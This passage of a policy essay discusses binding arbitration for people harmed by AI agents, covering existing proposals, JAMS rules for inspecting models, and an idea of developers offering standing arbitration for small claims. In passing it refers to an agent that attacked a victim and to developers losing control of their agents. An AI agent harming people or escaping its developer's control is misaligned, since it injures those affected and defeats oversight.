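AI proposals have adopted parts of this but don't seem to have combined them. Brundage and colleagues would use arbitration for disputes between auditors and developers. The Future of Life Institute wants to ban forced arbitration after catastrophes and give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue. The six-year period would help people who take a long time to learn whose agent attacked them. Neither proposal would create a forum for a case as small as the dentist's.

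Procedures for arbitrating AI disputes are further along than agreement to use them. In 2024, JAMS, an American arbitration company, published rules for disputes about AI systems. The rules let an expert inspect a model in a secure place, so the developer doesn't have to give the other side a copy. This addresses one of developers' main objections to sharing evidence, but the rules apply only if both sides have agreed to use them.

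There doesn't appear to be a detailed public proposal under which anyone harmed by an AI agent could take its developer to binding arbitration. Somebody would still have to decide which losses count, who appoints the arbitrators, which logs developers must keep, and where the money comes from.

A developer wouldn't have to wait for all of that. It could publish an offer to arbitrate any claim below, say, $100,000, and a victim would accept by filing. In many investment treaties, a government similarly offers to arbitrate with investors from another country before it knows who they will be. Five hundred claims like the dentist's would cost the developer $20 million plus fees, which OpenAI or Anthropic could afford. The developer might worry more about what the claims would reveal, since California is already trying to find out how often OpenAI has lost control of its agents.
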